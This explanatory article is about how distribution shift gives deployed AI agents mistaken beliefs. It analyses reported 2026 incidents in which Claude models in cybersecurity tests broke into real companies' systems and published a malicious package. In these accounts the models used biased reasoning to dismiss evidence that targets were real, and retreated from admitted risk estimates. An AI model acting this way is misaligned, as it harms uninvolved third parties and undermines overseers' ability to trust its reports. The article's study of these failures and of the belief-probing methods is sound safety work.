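# Out-of-distribution robustness as a remedy for mistaken beliefs in deployed AI agents

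## How a change of conditions makes an agent's beliefs wrong

Out-of-distribution (OOD) robustness is the capacity of a machine-learning system to behave acceptably in situations that were absent or very rare in its training. Most research on it concerns classifiers, which are programs that sort images or documents into categories. Plaut points out in *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution* that agents have received less attention, although they pose the most serious safety risks. An agent is an AI system that takes actions in steps and receives observations in return, such as a program that repairs software by editing files and running the tests, or a robot that pours a liquid and then looks at the beaker. An agent learns what to expect from its training, so when it is used in different conditions, it can expect the wrong things and act on those expectations, even if its goal is exactly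 what its designers wanted.

### Beliefs, and where they come from

A belief is whatever an agent treats as true of its situation, in its behaviour, statements or internal state. The word implies a standard, though not consciousness. *Are language models rational?* (2024), a philosophical paper, distinguishes beliefs from other inner states by the fact that a belief is defective if it is not true.

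Whether the word "belief" is useful for AI systems is partly an empirical question. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (Smolin and Wilder, 2026) tested a range of models on 500 cases in each of three settings: screening patients for kidney disease, rounds of the deception game Werewolf, and forecasts of social-science experiments. Each model received 16 differently framed requests about each case, asking it to give a probability, make a decision, or take or refuse a bet. Smolin and Wilder used some of the answers to infer a single number per case, representing the model's degree of belief, and checked whether that number predicted the other answers. For the most capable models, it ranked the held-back answers correctly in roughly 80 to 95% of comparisons. It did much worse for weaker models. Every case turned on a yes-or-no question, so the result is a good reason to speak of an agent's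 belief that a server is real, but a weaker reason to speak of its beliefs about a long task as a whole.

An agent needs beliefs about its current situation and about the effects of its actions. *EvoBelief* (2026), a method for letting language-model agents revise their assumptions, stores the two separately. It clears beliefs about the situation at the end of each episode but keeps beliefs about the effects of actions. An office agent could be wrong about its situation, treating a full folder as empty, or about the effects of its actions, treating deletion as reversible on a system that keeps no copies.

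Both sorts of belief reflect a distribution, which is the range of situations an agent can meet and how often each occurs. A distribution shift is a difference between the training distribution and the deployment distribution. A situation is out-of-distribution if it was absent or very rare in training. A shift can occur without any out-of-distribution situations if familiar situations appear in new proportions.

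Some shift is close to unavoidable for agents. Live databases, websites and financial systems "cannot absorb the exploratory behavior of an agent under training", as *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) puts it, so developers build simulated ones. *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, lists narrow coverage of scenarios as a drawback of building simulated environments by hand. Plaut argues that even perfect coverage would not last, because the world keeps changing and an agent may meet situations that were not possible during its training.

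It is harder to define what is out-of-distribution for agents built on large language models, because their training has several stages, each with its own distribution. *Agentic AIs Are the Missing Paradigm for Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Foundation Models* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a coding instruction has an unusual format. The instruction may be familiar from the huge text collection used in the first stage but out-of-distribution for the later stage that taught the model to follow instructions. The model then has the knowledge but fails to follow the instruction. Developers often disclose little of the first-stage data, so outsiders cannot directly compare it with the deployment data.

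### Three ways for conditions to change

The standard description of a shift uses x for what the system observes and y for the right answer. P(x) is how often each observation occurs, P(y) is how often each answer is right, and P(y|x) is how likely an answer is to be right given the observation.

In covariate shift, the distribution of inputs, P(x), changes, but the probability of each label given an input, P(y|x), does not. *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021), a textbook, gives the example of a program that learns to tell cats from dogs in photographs and then has to do it with cartoons. A drawn cat is still a cat, but the program may misclassify it because nothing in its training required it to classify drawn cats correctly.

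Label shift is a change in P(y), the frequency of the answers. Diseases cause symptoms, and a given disease goes on causing the same symptoms however many people have it, so P(x|y) holds still while P(y) moves. During a pandemic, *Bias Assessment and Data Drift Detection in Medical Image Analysis* (2024) notes, a patient with given symptoms can be likelier to have the disease than before. Bayes' rule makes the reason plain:

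$$P(y|x)=\frac{P(x|y)\,P(y)}{P(x)}$$

If P(y) changes and P(x|y) does not, P(y|x) generally changes too. The table of shift types in *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) lists P(y|x) as changing in this case. For example, if a disease becomes more common but its symptoms stay the same, a patient with those symptoms is more likely to have it. A doctor who kept last year's habits would diagnose too few cases, even if they read symptoms as carefully as before.

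Concept shift is a change in P(y|x), the relation between observations and answers, so the same observation now has a different correct answer. Names for soft drinks vary across the United States, so a translation program that picks the right word for a drink in one region picks the wrong word for the same drink in another. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* calls this the hardest kind of shift for any learner, since nothing in the training data indicates it.

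Correcting for a change in conditions requires assuming that something stays fixed. The textbook gives an extreme example in which all the pictures stay the same but every label flips, so that "cat" now means dog. Because the inputs look exactly as they did in training, no program could detect the change from them, let alone correct for it.

### Sound reasoning from a wrong starting point

An invented example shows how label shift affects an agent. Suppose that 99 of every 100 environments in its training were simulations and one was real. The agent then finds evidence, perhaps the irregular delays of a busy server, that is 20 times more likely in a real environment than in a simulated one. The easiest way to calculate the probability that this environment is real is to use odds, multiplying the odds before the evidence by 20, the strength of the evidence.

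$$\frac{1}{99}\times 20=\frac{20}{99},\qquad \frac{20}{20+99}\approx 17\%$$

In training, 17% is the right answer. An agent that treated every such environment as simulated would be correct five times out of six.

Now the developers release the agent into a setting where half of the environments are real. The odds before the evidence are 1 to 1, the same evidence raises them to 20 to 1, and the correct probability is 20/21, or about 95%. The agent uses its old starting odds, so it still arrives at 17%.

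The agent has reasoned soundly. It gives the evidence a weight of 20, which is correct in both places. Its only error is the starting probability, which was accurate in training. More evidence would eventually correct the error. A second independent sign of the same strength takes the agent to about 80%, and a third to about 99%. But the agent may act after only the first sign and wipe a customer's database that it believes is a dummy. Multiplying the agent's odds by 99 would restore the correct 95%, but that requires knowing the new proportion, which the agent usually doesn't know.

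Real language models do not keep a starting probability in a table, and it is unclear how much a belief about the setting affects their behaviour. In *SayDo* (2026), a set of simulated robot-control tests, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of episodes where its written reasoning showed a suspicion that a hazardous task was a test, compared with 39% of other episodes. The difference ran in the same direction for two other open-weight models. This is only a correlation, and the paper finds no systematic influence on outcomes. In one episode, the model reasoned that the test might call for a refusal but poured the liquid anyway. Models that believe a setting is artificial are not always more cautious, either. In 2026, Claude models that had been told they were in a simulation broke into real systems, though their developer, Anthropic, no longer treats the models' own statements as proof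 of what they believed.

### Cues that stop working

An agent can also start from the right probability but misjudge the evidence. The usual cause is a spurious cue, a feature that was correlated with the right answer in training but does not cause it, so the correlation may not hold in new conditions. *Dive into Deep Learning* describes a company that trained a roadside detector for self-driving cars partly on images from a game engine. The detector did very well on new images from the engine but failed badly in a real car, because it had learned to recognize the single simple texture that the engine used for every roadside.

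Suppose, in the same invented example, that a banner reading "staging" appears in 90% of the simulated training environments and 1% of the real ones. The agent learns that the banner is 90 times as likely in a simulated environment as in a real one. In deployment, half of the simulated servers carry the banner, but careless administrators have also left it on half of the real ones, so it no longer helps to tell them apart. Even if the agent starts with the correct odds of 1 to 1, it will put the chance of a simulation at 99% when it sees the banner, although the right figure is 50%. Correcting the starting odds, which would have fully fixed the first error, therefore does not fix this one.

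Fresh test data from the same source will not expose such a cue, because the cue works there too. Plaut cites neural networks that learned to detect pneumonia from one hospital's X-rays and did worse on X-rays from other hospitals than on unseen ones from the first. The textbook gives a more extreme example from a startup that some of its authors advised. The company wanted a blood test for a disease of older men and took its healthy samples from university students. Without learning anything about the disease, a classifier could separate the two groups almost perfectly by age, hormone levels or diet.

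A system's own decisions can also cause a distribution shift, because relying on a cue can make it stop being predictive. In another of the textbook's examples, a lender's model finds that loan applicants in Oxford shoes repay and applicants in sneakers default. Once the lender acts on this, applicants notice and all wear Oxfords, so the shoes no longer predict repayment.

### Why agents suffer more than classifiers

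Conditions ordinarily change for an agent because its actions help determine what it observes next. Mistaking a cat for a dog doesn't change which picture a classifier sees next, but an agent that forms a false belief early on acts on it, and those actions affect the observations from which it forms later beliefs.

A robot that learns by imitation trains on the states that an expert passed through. Once deployed, it may make a small mistake that takes it to a state the expert would seldom have reached. *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (2026) explains that the robot's observations there are out-of-distribution, which makes further mistakes more likely. Roboticists call this compounding errors, and it can happen even when nothing outside the robot has changed.

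Suppose an agent errs with probability ε at each of the H steps of a task, and after its first error it fails every later step. The first error falls on step t with probability ε(1−ε)^(t−1), and the agent then loses H−t+1 steps, including step t. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) uses this argument to explain Ross and Bagnell's 2010 result that the expected loss can grow with εH², whereas it would be only εH if each error affected only its own step. With an error rate of 1%, the agent loses about 2 steps on average in a 20-step task and about 37 in a 100-step task, compared with 0.2 and 1 if errors did not affect later steps. The 2020 paper also proves that, without further assumptions, no imitation-learning algorithm can avoid the quadratic growth in the worst case.

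Real agents sometimes recover from mistakes, so it is pessimistic to assume that a lost agent stays lost. Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, studied 2,518 runs in software engineering, computer use and biological data analysis, in which human annotators marked the first mistake. Agents still solved the task after that mistake in 30.5% of runs, and never detected the mistake in 38.5%. Where the data had labels for every step, a step was roughly 11 to 14 times more likely to be wrong if the previous one was wrong. That ratio does not isolate the effect of the action loop, since a hard stretch of a task would also cluster errors. Also, not every mistake in the collection is a false belief. The comparison between fields is perhaps more informative. Software agents often missed their own mistakes but recovered because the environment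 gave them rich feedback, while computer-use agents noticed more of their mistakes but got less feedback and stayed stuck.

In a smaller study of the mistaken beliefs themselves, *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) used a language model to trace 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems to their original errors. The median error occurred 18% of the way through the run. In 72% of the runs, the record contained evidence against the error before the failure, and in 88% of those, no agent acted on it. Because the sample contains only failures, it cannot show how often agents catch a false belief in time. The annotating model also rated its confidence as high for only 38 records.

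The same paper opens with an agent in a simulated software company that had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, for the location of a code repository. Logged into the office chat as an administrator, the agent renamed its own account "Alex Turner" and sent the question to somebody else. It spent the remaining 81 turns reporting that it was still waiting for a reply. Waiting seemed reasonable because the agent believed Alex had the question. Two earlier observations had shown evidence of the mistake, but waiting produced no new observation that would have forced the agent to reconsider.

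Language models are also subject to a feedback loop through the text they work from. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) describes self-conditioning, in which a model errs more often when its context contains its own earlier errors. Larger models were no less prone to it. Showing models only the most recent turns let them keep going for longer, but this works only for tasks that need no long memory. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026), in its review of earlier experiments, reports that the effect disappears when a model reasons at length before answering. Self-conditioning may therefore matter less for agents that work that way. Longer reasoning would not remove the loop through the environment, however. It might have led the chat agent to check its message, but the account would still have had the wrong name.

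### Errors of belief, goal and skill

An agent that does harm under distribution shift may have made an error of belief, goal or skill. In an error of belief, the agent competently pursues the intended goal but treats something untrue as true, like the agent that wipes a live database because it mistakes the database for a dummy. In an error of goal, or goal misgeneralization, the agent competently pursues a goal that matched the intended one only in training. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes a game-playing agent that learned on levels with a coin at the far right. When the experimenters moved the coin, the agent ran past it to the right-hand wall. In an error of skill, the agent cannot achieve the intended goal in the new conditions. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) calls this a capability generalization failure.

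It matters which of these is at fault, because fixing one can make another worse. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) considers an agent that plans with one model of what its actions will cause and another of what is worth achieving. Improving the first model normally helps, but if the second is biased, better predictions may only make the agent more competent at pursuing the wrong goal.

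### Staying correct, and noticing in time

OOD robustness can mean two different abilities, and a system can have one without the other. The first is staying correct under distribution shift, as when a program trained on photographs recognizes a cartoon cat. The second is detecting the shift and acting safely, as when the program flags the picture as unlike anything in its training data and leaves the decision to a person.

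Plaut argues that staying correct cannot be the only goal. He imagines a robot that learns to make coffee on a counter that holds only mugs and ingredients. In deployment, the counter also holds a vase. Breaking the vase might be bad, good or neutral, and the training data are consistent with all three, so learning better from those data cannot settle the question. A developer could add vases to the training data, but could not add every object that might appear on a kitchen counter. The robot can instead recognize that the vase is new, keep clear of it, and ask about it.

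Some changes in conditions are also hard to detect. In the hypothetical example of the busy server, the agent had already seen the same evidence in training, in both real and simulated environments, so a detector that compares single inputs with the training data would have no basis for flagging it. Only the frequency of the evidence has changed. If it appears in 40% of real environments and 2% of simulated ones, the agent would have seen it in about 2.4% of its training episodes and would now see it in 21%. Detecting that difference takes several episodes, and the agent may have already wiped the database in the first.

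## Finding out whether a mistaken belief caused the failure

Investigators can find out whether a mistaken belief caused a failure by correcting the belief, keeping everything else the same, and checking whether the agent behaves differently. Suppose an agent wiped a live database that it believed was a dummy. If copies of the agent leave the database alone once they know it is live, the mistaken belief caused the failure. If they wipe it anyway, correcting the belief would not have prevented the failure, and investigators should examine the agent's goal or how much risk it will accept.

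An agent built on a language model chooses its words partly at random, so copies of it can act differently in the same situation. The investigators therefore need many runs with each version of the evidence, and they compare how often the harmful action occurs:

$$\Delta = P(\text{harm}\mid\text{original evidence}) - P(\text{harm}\mid\text{corrected evidence})$$

A large Δ suggests that the mistaken belief caused the failure. A Δ near zero is harder to interpret, because investigators can usually change only the evidence the agent reads, and the agent may not believe it. They have to check separately whether the belief changed. A Δ near zero is evidence against the belief as the cause only if the belief changed and the harm continued.

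The correction should also state only the fact that the agent had wrong. A note that reads "this database is live, so leave it alone" adds an order to the fact. An agent that then leaves the database alone might only be following the order, and might have been willing to wipe the database even if it had known it was live.

### CoinRun, where belief and goal are hard to separate

The best-known example of a wrong goal is the agent in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* that ran past the coin after the experimenters moved it. In the game, CoinRun, the agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to the coin, which earns 10 points and is the only way to score.

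The agent still dodged enemies and cleared obstacles, so it had kept its skill. To make "kept its skill but has the wrong goal" precise, the paper compares two explanations of a path τ through the game. One is that an agent pursuing some goal R produced it:

$$p_{\text{agt}}(\tau)=\sum_R p_{\text{agt}}(\tau\mid R)\,\eta_{\text{agt}}(R)$$

Here η(R) is how plausible the goal R was before anyone saw the path. For the other explanation, p_dev is the same kind of sum over "devices", which are fixed rules of behaviour that don't pursue a goal. Goal misgeneralization occurs when the agent earns little reward in the new conditions and p_agt is on average larger than p_dev. The experimenters could calculate both sums in a small grid world. The probability that a goal-directed agent produced the path was 0.9999 for a path to the place where the goal used to be, and 0.07 for a path from a policy that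 had memorized its moves and then got lost.

This calculation can distinguish a wrong goal from a lack of skill, but not from a wrong belief. An agent that wanted the coin but was convinced that coins are always at the far right would take the same path and get the same score. The paper's introduction includes the possibility that an agent "might not recognize the coin" in a new place, which sounds more like an error of belief. The same problem arises whenever we infer goals from behaviour alone, because behaviour depends on beliefs and goals together, and almost any action can serve almost any goal given a suitable false belief.

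In a further test, the experimenters made the end wall passable. The agent reached the wall 114 times, and each time it went through and kept moving right. An agent that expected to find the coin at the wall should have stopped there. The only belief that still fits is a stranger one, that the coin is always somewhere farther to the right.

The system contained a false belief of a kind, but it did not drive the behaviour. The training method used a second network, called the critic, to estimate how much reward was still to come. Across 950 images, its estimates were much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and whether a coin was present made no discernible difference. But the network that chooses the moves took the agent straight past the spot where the critic's estimate was highest. The critic is used only during training, so correcting its estimate during a test level would not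 have changed what the agent did.

A mistaken belief is a more natural explanation for another game in the same paper, in which the agent earns reward by opening chests with keys. The agent trained on levels with twice as many chests as keys, then played levels with twice as many keys as chests. It went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chest, although half of the keys were useless. An agent whose only goal was to open chests, but which still believed keys were scarce, would do much the same. The paper instead describes a learned goal of collecting keys, and one observation supports that. The agent occasionally left chests unopened and spent the rest of an episode trying to reach the keys in its inventory, which the game displays in a corner of the screen.

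Retraining the agent also doesn't show whether a mistaken belief caused the failure. When the experimenters placed the coin randomly in just 2% of the training levels, the agent went for the coin far more often, but that would happen whether those levels had corrected a belief or a goal.

There is a practical reason to call the CoinRun failure a wrong goal: better information would not fix it. The agent works from images of the level, so it already has the coin's position whenever it runs past one, but it doesn't use that information. It has no memory and reads no text, so nobody can give it the position more clearly than the image already does.

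### The 2026 intrusions and Anthropic's two explanations

Investigators can do more with a language-model agent, because they can edit the text it works from and run it again. Break-ins by Claude models in 2026 gave them a reason to do this. Anthropic regularly tests its models with capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model must break into a mock computer network and retrieve a hidden piece of data. After OpenAI disclosed in July that its models had escaped a test environment, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found three incidents in which a Claude model had entered the systems of real organizations. The prompts had described the environment as a simulation without internet access and had set no limits on where the models could look. The models could reach the internet because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the partner that built the exercises.

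Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package in a public registry. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database. An internal research model lost access to its target when the test environment automatically shut the machine down after 24 hours. The model then searched the surrounding network and broke into an unrelated company's system. In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose name almost matched its fictional target's.

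In its first explanation, published on 30 July, Anthropic attributed the incidents to a false belief. According to *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the models took the real systems for parts of the exercise, "arguably reasonably", because the prompt had ruled out internet access. Such exercises often include realistic details, so a realistic target was not clear evidence of a real one. Anthropic judged the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment, the match between a model's behavior and its developers' intentions. It was somewhat encouraged that the research model, the newest of the three, had stopped when it realized its target was real.

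Six weeks later Anthropic revised this account. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) attributes the incidents to two faults in the models. One is biased reasoning, which means interpreting evidence selectively to justify what the model is already doing. The other is recklessness, a willingness to keep pursuing the task even when this could cause harm. Anthropic no longer took the models' statements about their beliefs at face value, but it still found no sign of a goal beyond the assigned exercise.

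The revised account also added a fourth incident, from January 2026. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had accidentally made its target unreachable and tried to abandon the task, but a fault in the test software prevented it from quitting. It then broke into a third party's machine. A wider search of about 481 million transcripts found nothing else as severe.

### Four methods for finding out what a model believed

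Anthropic used four methods in its second investigation. The most direct was to read the model's reasoning, the text it writes to itself between actions. This text shows the model's stated reasons in order, but language models don't write down everything that influences them.

The investigators also questioned the model as if someone had interrupted the run. They cut off a transcript, inserted a message from a human, and recorded the model's answer. The answers depended heavily on the wording of the question. "What's going on?" often produced a different response from "Are you connected to the real internet?"

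To run the diagnostic test, the researchers changed the evidence at a chosen point in a transcript, ran the model from there many times, and had a second language model judge whether the harmful action still occurred. When a run continued over several turns, a Claude model simulated the responses of the outside systems, and these simulated responses can differ from real ones. The earlier part of the transcript also stays in place, so a model may carry on attacking partly because the text before it is already full of attacks.

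The last method was to inspect the network's activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text. One tool, the natural language autoencoder, turns activations into a paragraph of plain language. Another, the template lens, measures how closely an activation resembles the average activation that comes before a given word, such as "perhaps". The autoencoder's descriptions can contain made-up details, and the template lens gives only a score for a single word.

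Anthropic trusts the models' reasoning and answers most, because researchers have the most experience in interpreting them. That ranking is debatable here, since both methods depend on a model knowing why it acted and reporting it honestly, and biased reasoning puts this in doubt. Resampling doesn't depend on the model's self-knowledge. It is also less affected by the judging model's errors, because a judge that is too strict or too lenient distorts both sides of a comparison in much the same way.

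### Mythos 5 and the evidence it explained away

Mythos 5 reached the real internet at about the 30th of its 1,881 actions and soon decided to publish the malicious package. It wrote in its reasoning that uploading the package to the real registry would be a real attack and unacceptable, then concluded that the internet around it was simulated, which it never tested systematically.

To find out whether the model could recognize the evidence, Anthropic showed each piece of output from the run to a separate copy of Mythos 5, without the context. The copies judged that 79% of the pieces probably came from real systems. During the run itself, the model clearly labelled the output as evidence of the real internet in only three cases, about 1% of its actions. It treated the output as part of the simulation in 72% and did not address whether it was real in the remaining 27%.

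Some of that gap is legitimate, because the copies saw single pieces of output without the original prompt, and a model told it has no internet access should need more evidence before it concludes the opposite. Suppose it starts with odds of 99 to 1 in favour of a simulation, and each new sign is twice as likely on the real internet as in a simulation. Seven independent signs multiply the odds of the real internet by 2⁷, or 128, making it slightly more likely than a simulation. With these invented numbers, the prompt could excuse the first few mistakes but not hundreds.

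The signs are not independent, though, if the alternative is a complete replica of the internet, because a good enough replica would reproduce all of them. Mythos 5 reasoned this way. When it found many real domains, it called its surroundings a very elaborate simulation, and when security scanners installed its package, it took them for scripted actors. This hypothesis can explain any evidence, so an agent that adopts it should at least consider how likely anyone was to build a replica of the internet, with working payment processors, for a single exercise.

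The model's answers to questions changed in a way that the evidence doesn't explain. Shortly after it committed to the plan, it acknowledged in about 88% of its answers that its actions might affect real systems. By action 250 the share had fallen to about 15%, and by the time it published the package it was close to zero. Then the software condensed the transcript into a summary for the second time, a routine step known as compaction, and the share rose to about 40%. The accumulated text of the run apparently helped sustain the belief.

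Mythos 5 also admitted possible harm more often when the question described the answer as a private note that no operator would read (27% of answers, compared with 13% otherwise). If its answers had reflected only a belief based on the evidence, this rate would not have changed with the audience.

In the diagnostic test, when the model was about to commit to its plan, Anthropic added realistic details to the preceding output, such as genuine-looking certificate information. The share of runs in which the model said the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it went on to act against outside systems stayed at about 45%. Evidence that the systems were fake didn't change the rate of such actions either. In one of these runs, the model noted that it was looking at either the real registry or a very complete simulation, and added "proceeding regardless".

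The added evidence led the model to hedge a great deal, but it may have barely changed what the model expected to happen. A model can admit that a target might be real without believing that it is. When the investigators later asked whether the model's actions might affect real people or systems, the share of runs answering yes rose only from 10% to 17%, with overlapping error bars. The experiment therefore doesn't show that the model's belief had no influence on its actions.

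A stronger correction did change the model's behavior. When the investigators added a single line identifying the server as a live host on the public internet, not an emulated service, the share of runs in which the model uploaded the package by its original route fell to zero. In 22% of runs, it looked for a simulated way to upload the package instead. Since the line contained a fact and no instruction, this is good evidence that a belief was one of the causes.

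Mythos 5 therefore held back when it was certain that the target was real, and carried on when the target might be. A cautious agent would stop much sooner. If p is the probability that the target is real, H the harm of attacking a real target, and B the benefit of going on, the agent should proceed only if

$$p\,H < B$$

If the harm is 100 times the benefit, for example, the agent should stop as soon as p exceeds 1%. This test doesn't work if the agent adjusts p until its plan passes. In one exchange, an interviewer asked Mythos 5 how likely its target was to be real, and it answered 5%. When the interviewer asked why it was carrying on, it called the figure a lazy hedge and lowered it to 1 or 2% at most. In 56% of such exchanges, the model retreated from its admission in this way and claimed to be certain it was in a simulation. It stopped or reduced its activity in 7%.

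Inspecting the activations added only a little evidence. The model's text described the environment as simulated in 234 actions, and for 44 of these, the autoencoder's description of the activations included a sign that the environment was real. With the template lens, traces of words like "probably" and "perhaps" appeared at 11.6% of positions in sentences describing the environment as simulated, compared with 8.2% in similar text. Both results are consistent with doubts that the model didn't write down. Anthropic considers them inconclusive, which seems right given how easily the autoencoder can produce unsupported details.

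Another way to run the comparison is to keep the evidence the same and change the model. Anthropic gave other Claude models the same transcript, cut off just before the original model committed to the action, and looked at what they did next. Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 5 declined to go ahead every time, Mythos 5.1 declined in about 85% of cases, and Mythos 5 in about 23%. A misleading prompt therefore doesn't fully explain the failure, because every model received the same prompt. However, these models were continuing another model's work for only one turn, which may make it easier to stop. When given the research model's transcript instead, Opus 5 almost never declined.

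### A second set of experiments on Mythos 5

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, had its own incident with Mythos 5, this time with internet access deliberately turned on. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model acted outside the exercise in nine of 43 runs, affecting real people and organizations. In the most serious case, it tried to get malicious code into a real software project and referred to the people it was targeting as characters in the exercise.

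Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, applied the diagnostic test to this case. They added statements to the summary the model works from after a compaction, indicating that the project's maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. Some copies of the model then resumed the task for up to 50 turns, with simulated responses from the outside world. Others answered direct questions about the maintainer and the limits of the exercise.

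After about four such additions, Mythos 5 answered more often than not that the attack would be harmful and out of bounds. After 16 additions, the copies that resumed the task still attacked in every sample. When Järviniemi and colleagues also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", three of 25 copies still attacked. Because that section is an order, the restraint of the other 22 is evidence of the model's obedience rather than its beliefs.

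When asked, a model can therefore report a belief quite different from the one it acts on. Smolin and Wilder found that a single degree of belief predicted most of a capable model's answers and bets, but their cases were self-contained decisions, whereas this was a long task already under way. A question also draws the model's attention to something it might not otherwise consider. Of the runs in which the tested models attacked, between 11% and 57% included explicit reasoning about real harm, depending on the model. Järviniemi and colleagues found the same mismatch between answers and actions in six of the seven models they compared, although the wording of the question mattered here too. When they asked only whether the maintainer was real, the mismatch was clear in just three models.

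The 16 statements failed in this experiment even though a single line had worked in Anthropic's. Anthropic's line appeared in the newest output and described the server that the model was about to use. The 16 statements were in a long summary, and some of them conflicted with the rest of it. The model in this experiment was also further along with its plan and was about to submit the malicious code. Neither group tested which of these differences mattered, but Anthropic's separate experiments with reminders of the task's limits also suggest that recent text has more influence.

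Järviniemi and colleagues also examined models' arguments that the maintainer was simulated, and listed 15 types they considered clearly invalid. One common argument, which Mythos 5 often made, was that the maintainer was an AI because the project contained a file of instructions for AI coding assistants. A human who uses such assistants would have the same file, so its presence is equally likely either way and should not change the odds.

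All of the invalid arguments favoured the conclusion that let the task continue. The paper calls this "motivated reasoning" and suggests that the motive is to finish the assigned task, but acknowledges that the evidence for the motive is indirect. An honest but strong expectation of being in a simulation could also produce a one-sided pattern. Lack of ability is a less plausible explanation, because Mythos 5 gave more invalid arguments than less capable Claude models did.

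METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, has agreed with Anthropic to investigate the four earlier incidents over an initial eight weeks, with access to transcripts and staff. AISI is sharing its own transcripts with METR for a separate review. An outside check would be valuable because the results so far come from the models' developer and an institute that worked closely with it.

### The research model that stopped once

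In July, the internal research model looked like the reassuring case. It used about 50,000 tokens, or fragments of words, to test whether the internet was real. It wrongly concluded that it wasn't, but stopped its attack when it later recognized the name of a real company.

Anthropic then replayed the moment of recognition many times, letting the model take up to ten further actions. It stopped in only 5.5% of the replays. If the model had the same independent chance of stopping in every further ten actions, about half of the runs would have ended after some 120 actions, since 0.945¹² is roughly 0.5. But if a model that fails to stop once tends to keep failing, the attack could have continued indefinitely. Anthropic does not know which is closer to the truth. Either way, it was lucky that the model stopped in the original run, and one run is too little evidence to judge how a model responds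 to the truth.

The researchers next changed what the model believed. When they replaced the company's name and other details with obviously fictitious ones, the model never stopped. They also wrote the first words of the model's reasoning, a technique called prefilling. The model stopped in 100% of replays when they wrote that the situation was real, and in none when they wrote that it was a simulation. It stopped in 14% when the opening was neutral, so prefilling itself accounts for little of the effect.

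This is the clearest evidence in any of the incidents that a belief caused the failure. However, a prefill makes the model appear to have reached the conclusion by itself, which skips the step from evidence to belief, where the research model had gone wrong. Separate copies had judged 66% of the evidence from its testing period to be real, while the model itself had labelled only 31% as real. When Anthropic replayed that period, the model arrived at the simulation theory again in 75% of cases.

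Unambiguous evidence during testing also worked, but only partly. The model interpreted it correctly and never tried to attack those targets, but it then always looked for other targets that might be simulated. Even after its belief about one machine was corrected, the model still needed a machine to attack, so it was likely to make the same mistake about another. A further experiment, in which the model was allowed to give up the task, suggests that lacking this option was part of the problem.

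### Opus 4.7 and the question of permission

Opus 4.7 correctly identified the target as a real company. Its reasoning mentioned a real website and real users, and when Anthropic asked whether the target was an operating company, it answered yes 89% of the time. When asked whether it was authorized to access the system, it also answered yes 75% of the time. It seems to have assumed that a company with the right name, reachable from the exercise network, must have an arrangement with the organizers.

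The researchers could therefore correct either of two beliefs, and they tried both. The table shows how often the model still engaged with the company's system after each change.

| Change to the transcript | Only read pages or data | Altered data, scanned, or tried to bypass a login |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.9% | 20.8% |
| Registration record showing a long-established business | 50% | 16.7% |
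| Banner on the company's system stating that access is not permitted | 20.8% | 2.1% |
| Note from the operator prohibiting access | 0% | 0% |

More proof that the company was real made no meaningful difference, as one would expect if the model already knew. Information about permission stopped most of the attack, but this information is hard to separate from an order, since telling the model that access is not permitted also forbids access. The banner is closer to a pure correction than the operator's note because it came from the company, not from anyone in charge of the model. The model still read some data with the banner in place.

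The false belief was also shallow. In replays of the key moments, the model questioned ownership or authorization only 1.5% of the time. But when Anthropic asked who had given the authorization and whether it covered a real company's live system, the model answered every time, without any new evidence, that it had no authorization. In another set of answers, it put the chance that the company had nothing to do with the exercise at 25% on average. Even if that estimate is correct, attacking a company with that much chance of being uninvolved is reckless.

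### What better beliefs would have fixed

Opus 4.7 would probably have left the company alone if it had known from the start which systems were part of the exercise. In July, Anthropic similarly suggested that a prompt with clear limits might have kept the models off the internet altogether. If the research model had firmly believed its target was real, it would not have attacked that target, but it would still have searched for another. The early version of Opus 4.6 always claimed to be authorized when asked, but nobody has rerun its transcript with that belief corrected, so we can only guess whether the belief caused the failure.

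The case of Mythos 5 is harder. In Anthropic's experiment, being certain of the truth stopped it from following its original plan, so a false belief was part of the cause. But deployed agents are seldom certain and usually have only evidence such as certificates, domain names and odd details. Better evidence of this kind would not have been enough, because Mythos 5 explained it away or carried on despite it.

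Part of the bias may come from training. Anthropic observes that many of its training environments are simulations, so its models may lean towards assuming they are in one when they are unsure. This would be a wrong starting probability of the kind label shift produces, and more varied or more realistic training might correct it. Such training would not correct the further assumption that harmful actions are acceptable in anything that might be a simulation. Mythos 5 justified reckless, dishonest or destructive actions on these grounds in about 0.025% of training episodes, where its belief that the setting was simulated was true.

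Anthropic did not find a single root cause, but one comparison suggests a remedy. It took a version of Mythos 5 from midway through training and continued training it on a wider set of tasks designed to teach appropriate limits. Some tasks of this type are impossible because of a legitimate obstacle, and the model earns reward only by accepting failure. The resulting model averaged about 2.8 on a scale from 1 to 10, where higher scores mean more biased reasoning, compared with 4.1 for the released Mythos 5. Practice in accepting failure gives the model no information about whether a network is real, but it seems to have made the model more honest about the evidence.

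## Testing the agent under changed conditions before release

Developers can look for mistaken beliefs before release through stress testing, which means deliberately changing the conditions an agent works in and watching what it does. More ordinary testing is a poor substitute, because the conditions that mislead an agent may hardly ever come up. The three incidents that Anthropic disclosed in July involved six runs out of 141,006, so 150 random runs would have had less than a 1% chance of including any of those six.

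### Listing what the agent takes for granted

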